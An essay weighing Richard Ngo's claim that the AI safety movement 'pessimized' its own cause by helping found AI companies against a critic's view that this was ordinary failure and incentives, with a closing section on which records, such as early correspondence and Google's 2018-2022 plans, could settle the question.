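Richard Ngo thinks AI safety is an example of what he calls pessimization, in which a movement brings about the opposite of what it wants. Sometimes an enemy causes this on purpose. Sometimes the movement causes it indirectly, by giving other people ideas or tools that they use for their own ends. Sometimes, in what Ngo calls the perverse form, the movement sabotages itself, because its members fear losing their cause if they succeed, or because they gain status by showing that they are powerful enough to ignore the group's values.

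He puts the founding of the AI companies in the indirect category. Early advocates made people aware of AGI but had few useful suggestions for what to do about it, and as a result much of that awareness led people to start companies. He also suspects that tests for dangerous capabilities, which safety researchers designed to prevent such capabilities, will help companies develop them.

A critic replied in *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* that no special theory is needed. Movements pick hard problems and face strong opposition, so they often lose, and a single mistake can outweigh years of good work. Opportunists also use popular causes to raise money. The critic objected that Ngo compares real movements with imaginary ones that make no mistakes, rather than with whoever would have taken their place. In the case of the AI risk communities, the critic thought that would have been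 cheerful futurists who hardly noticed the risks.

The simplest alternative to Ngo's theory is that companies follow ordinary incentives, whatever their founders believe. Much of the record since 2022 supports this. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which Willison quotes from the Musk lawsuit, Altman wrote that releasing a model helps to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful ones and "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Any company might want to deter competitors in this way. Transformer reports that DeepMind and OpenAI tightened limits on what their staff could publish at around the time they began to commercialise their products. Microsoft and Facebook also joined the AI race, though neither was founded to make AI safe.

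Altman's email also shows how an ordinary mistake can look like pessimization. He expected releases to discourage competitors, but two months after he wrote it, the release of ChatGPT encouraged them.

Incentives explain the early years much less well. In 2010 there was no revenue in AGI, and a founder who only wanted to get rich had easier ways to do it. Legg was already worried about AI when he helped to start DeepMind, and he had met the idea of Friendly AI through Yudkowsky's circle. Ngo's indirect mechanism fits these facts. Most likely, the movement helped to start the companies, and competition for money, staff and prestige then drove them, as it would have driven any company.

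There is less evidence for the perverse form. Habryka complained in 2022 that a lot of alignment research was suspiciously hard to tell apart from capabilities research, and thought this was because researchers gained more standing by presenting their work as both. Ngo has said that prestige helped draw him to OpenAI. But wanting a prestigious job is an ordinary incentive too, and doesn't require secret hostility to the cause.

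To support his broader claim that movements *tend* to defeat themselves, Ngo would need to count successes, such as the campaign against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as well as failures. The critic discusses communism, environmentalism and AI safety, which Ngo had used as examples because they seemed to have backfired. Ngo accepted several of the critic's points, including that people could use the word to demoralise anyone who tries something difficult. He hopes to describe the mechanisms more precisely, and said that failing to do so should count significantly against the idea.

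### What records could settle

Existing records could help settle some of this disagreement. DeepMind's early correspondence with investors could show whether anyone else was ready to invest when Thiel did. The introduction may have saved the founders a few weeks if someone was, or years if everyone else had refused. Dated emails can show what reasons founders gave before they had a reputation to protect, as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* has done for OpenAI. Early employees' other job offers would help show whether the movement brought them into AI or only affected which company they joined.

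Google's plans from 2018 to 2022 would be more useful than any of these. The case for a large effect would be much weaker if Google had budgeted for a model on the scale of GPT-3 before OpenAI trained one, and stronger if its managers kept turning such proposals down. Plans at Facebook and the large Chinese companies would show whether Google was unusual.

Archives can't show what these companies would have done with their plans in different circumstances, or whether somebody else would have made Yudkowsky's arguments if he hadn't. They also can't show whether speeding AI up was bad. One reader of the Lightcone post had lowered their estimate of the chance of AI doom from 80% to between 1% and 10%, and therefore thought Habryka and Pace had done far more good than they believed.
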